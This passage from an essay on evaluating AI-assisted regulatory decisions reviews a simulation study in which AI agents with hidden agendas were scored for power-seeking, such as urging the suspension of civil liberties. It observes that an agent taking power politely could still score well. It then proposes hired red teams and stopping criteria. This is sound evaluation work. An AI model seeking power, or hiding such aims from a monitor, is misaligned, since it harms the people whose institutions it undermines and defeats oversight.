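In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) tested how institutions affect AI agents by building a small society of 17 of them, including citizens, legislators and a prime minister. They gave the agents traumatic pasts and hidden agendas, then put them through a budget crisis and a water shortage. A program scanned what the agents said for signs of power-seeking, such as calls to suspend civil liberties.

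| Rules | Power-seeking score | Policies passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak rules and free debate | 1.85 | 2 |
| A charter of principles and free debate | 0.92 | 6 |
| The charter and an AI mediator | 0.45 | 9 |

Srinivasan and Patapati conclude that good institutions can restrain AI agents. But the legislators and prime minister received the charter as part of their instructions, so the result may largely show that language models do what they are told. An agent that took power politely could also get a good score. Srinivasan and Patapati acknowledge that they ran few simulations and simplified the personalities.

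The results are even weaker evidence about people, who have jobs to lose and can take bribes. In Shao's experiment, AI groups also agreed more often than the human groups they imitated. The regulator should use simulated participants mainly to find faults in the procedure, such as having no rule for a tied vote or a forecaster who drops out.

### Attackers, parallel runs and rules for stopping

Hired attackers are a better test of security. The regulator could give two teams $50,000 each and a month to change the result of a mock decision. One team would know only what the public knows, and the other would have the information a developer has. The regulator should get participants' consent beforehand, warning them that somebody may try to mislead them, and tell them afterwards what happened. If both teams fail, that is only mildly reassuring, because a real developer could spend a thousand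 times as much.

The next step is to run the whole chain alongside the existing procedure without letting it decide anything. Two separately drawn panels should consider each case. If they often disagree, the result depends too much on who was drawn. Two release decisions a year would provide very little data, so the regulator should also include smaller decisions, such as individual applications for vetted access.

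Past decisions would provide more cases, but AI forecasters may already know how those turned out. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes this problem in earlier tests, where search tools may have returned articles with the wrong dates. A parallel run also can't show whether members would take bribes, since nobody would pay for a vote that doesn't count.

The regulator should decide in advance what would make it stop. The team behind *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* doubled the forecasters' payments after seeing the results, and added its comparison group after the first experiment had ended. It was open about this and called the project an exploration, but a regulator that changed its test midway could make almost any process look successful. It might use criteria like these:

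| What to check | Stop if |
|---|---|
| Speed | Two of the first five decisions take more than 12 weeks |
| Forecasts | After 50 questions, the forecasters do no better than someone using past averages |
| Consistency | The two panels disagree in more than 3 of 10 cases |
| Security | A hired team changes a result and nobody notices |
| Participation | More than a quarter of the members drop out |

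A good process could still fail by bad luck. Two panels that normally disagree in 20% of cases have a 12% chance of disagreeing in at least 4 of the first 10. So stopping should mean finding out what went wrong before trying again. An outside auditor should decide whether the process has met the criteria, because the people who designed it will want to keep going.
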